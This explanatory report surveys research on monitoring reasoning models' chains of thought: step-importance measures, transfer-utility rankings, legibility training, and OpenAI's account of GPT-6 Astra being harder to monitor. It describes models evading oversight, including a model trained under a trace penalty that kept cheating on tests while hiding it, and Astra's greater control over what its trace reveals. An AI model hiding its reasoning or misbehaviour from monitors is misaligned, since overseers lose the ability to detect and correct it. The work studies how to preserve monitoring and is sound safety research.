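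Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In solutions from a small Qwen3 model, about 2% of steps were consequential. They trained other models to identify these steps from the text, then checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these picks were consequential, close to the most that measurement noise allowed, but in solutions that ended in a correct answer only 8% to 16% were, out of a possible 72%. Consequential steps may have been easier to identify in solutions with wrong answers partly because the step was often the final answer itself.

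Measuring importance directly would take too much compute for a live monitor. Du and colleagues had the model finish the problem 50 times from every step, so a trace of 300 steps would need about 15,000 continuations. The measure can also miss steps that matter. If a model would reliably work out an intermediate result whenever it continued from that point, writing the result down has an advantage of zero, even though the answer depends on the result.

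A sentence can be useful to a monitor without affecting the answer. Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge whether people in 100 anecdotes had behaved badly, and sometimes added a cue suggesting that they hadn't. The cue reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, because the model had usually settled on its verdict before it started reasoning. If such a response mentions the cue, that may have no measurable effect on the verdict, but a monitor can still learn from it what may have swayed the model. Similarly, o3's remarks about "watchers" could alert a monitor whether or not they affected what o3 did next.

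Monitoring a reasoning trace is easier than fully interpreting it, at least when the text is readable, because the monitor only needs evidence of misbehaviour, not an account of how the model reached every answer. It can get neither from the illegible use of a word like "marinade".

### Traces that weaker models can follow

A trace can also be hard to monitor because it leaves too much out. Developers may want a weaker model that they trust to watch a stronger one, as GPT-4o did in the cheating study. Roytburg and colleagues ran their test, in which a weaker model continues from part of a trace, on 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. The problems came from mathematics competitions, graduate science and law-school logic tests. The researchers averaged the accuracy of two small models over many cut-off points:

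transfer utility = (1/|X|) · Σ_x μ(x)

where μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps, and X is the set of cut-off points. A trace scores well if it helps early on, not just when it states the answer at the end.

Roytburg and colleagues say that the highest-performing models' traces ranked lowest. Their own rankings are more mixed, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility rank, out of 12 |
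|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ | 51% | 4 |

The claim fits OpenAI's two open models but not Kimi K2 Thinking or R1, which tied for the next-highest accuracy. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.39).

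Gibberish doesn't seem to explain the rankings either. GPT-OSS-120B lacks o3's odd vocabulary, but its concise traces gave weaker models little help. QwQ came fourth, even though Jose's study found illegible passages in its traces. Its traces may have scored well because they usually start out readable, and because this test used only problems that all the large models solved. Jose found more illegible text on harder questions, so the traces in this test may have contained less of it.

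The researchers also had small models check traces for errors. On mathematics problems with planted mistakes, a monitor's warnings were more often right when the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for Phi-3-mini. On science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length, probably because the monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts. These correlations don't prove that raising a model's transfer utility would make the model easier to monitor.

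### Training for readable traces

One remedy is to reward models for writing readable traces. Jose thought this would reduce performance only slightly, as Claude's readable traces suggest, while Sullivan and Koller expect a noticeable drop. The more serious worry is that a model could learn to write a convincing account that leaves out what determines its answers.

Baker and colleagues saw a model do something similar when they penalized it for revealing in its trace that it was cheating. Early in training, the penalty made the model more capable without increasing the cheating. With further training, the model learned to keep cheating without revealing it in the trace.

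That penalty targeted what the trace revealed, so the result doesn't show that rewarding clear English would have the same effect. A reward that penalized only gibberish wouldn't directly reward the model for hiding a plan it had stated clearly. But a judge that scores tidy explanations higher might also penalize the confused or suspicious passages that are most useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models to avoid putting strong pressure on traces, a tradeoff they call a monitorability tax.

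Roytburg and colleagues propose adding legibility to the training reward. They suggest that transfer utility could help, because a trace would earn this reward only if a weaker model could use it to solve the problem, however polished the prose. The strong model could still score well by stating the answer at the start, so they also measure how evenly the useful information is spread through the trace. But even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the trace was honest, because a model could find an answer one way and then write a textbook solution that reaches it another way.

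OpenAI normally hides traces from the automated graders that score a model's work during training, so that the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that graders accidentally read the traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's reassuring analysis of whether this damaged monitorability.

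Keeping the trace separate is also becoming harder. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that the company's ability to rely on trace monitoring is diminishing. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which can put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

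### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, the company had found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability.

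OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the decline to Astra being better at controlling its trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it, not to illegible text. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. That is good news about one kind of encoded reasoning, but a readable trace can still omit information a monitor needs.

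In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, listed four threats to monitoring: drift away from readable English, direct pressure on traces, indirect pressure on them, and a shift towards reasoning that never appears as text. He thought monitoring worked partly because models had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and partly because they struggled to leave things out even when told to.

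Astra weakens both of those protections. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But when OpenAI tested how well models could control traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures come from Astra's safety report, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Astra also solves more problems without writing any reasoning, and tends to write less when it does reason in text.

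Korbak attributes the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the trace or changes in architecture. He reports that control over the trace increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Across several generations, this control also rose along with the ability to work without a trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether greater intelligence is the whole explanation, because monitorability fell further than expected from the earlier trend.

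Another possible cause is recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same text through some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token. This lets it do more steps that each depend on the last without writing anything down. Pachocki says that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would limit how many hidden steps the technique could have added. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more worried that other companies would follow suit and take the technique further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all.

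Whatever the cause, Astra's case resembles filler computation more than a private language, because the problem is reasoning that is missing from the trace. Replacing every odd word with plain English wouldn't solve it.

### The view that monitoring matters little

A commenter under *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* thinks this loss is unimportant. The commenter argues that work on reasoning traces does little to reduce existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future), and that researchers and funders have followed a fashion. The comment compares trace monitoring to searching a teenager's phone for suspicious messages. In this view, a dangerous AI wouldn't announce its plans, and text that people can't monitor is no cause for concern.

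The commenter also thinks such work can do harm, citing an argument against training agents on an evaluator's opinion of their plans. That argument is a reason not to reward or penalize traces, but it doesn't count against reading them. The commenter adds that developers ignore even advice that safety researchers agree on, and cites the accidental exposure of traces during at least 8% of training, apparently referring to Anthropic's error with Claude Mythos Preview.

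Models' traces have included plans to misbehave, and reading them has helped catch the misbehavior. In Baker and colleagues' study, the monitor found the trick of skipping tests before the researchers did. But that model had no particular reason to hide what it was doing. The commenter's argument is stronger for a model that knows people are reading its trace and can control what it writes there.
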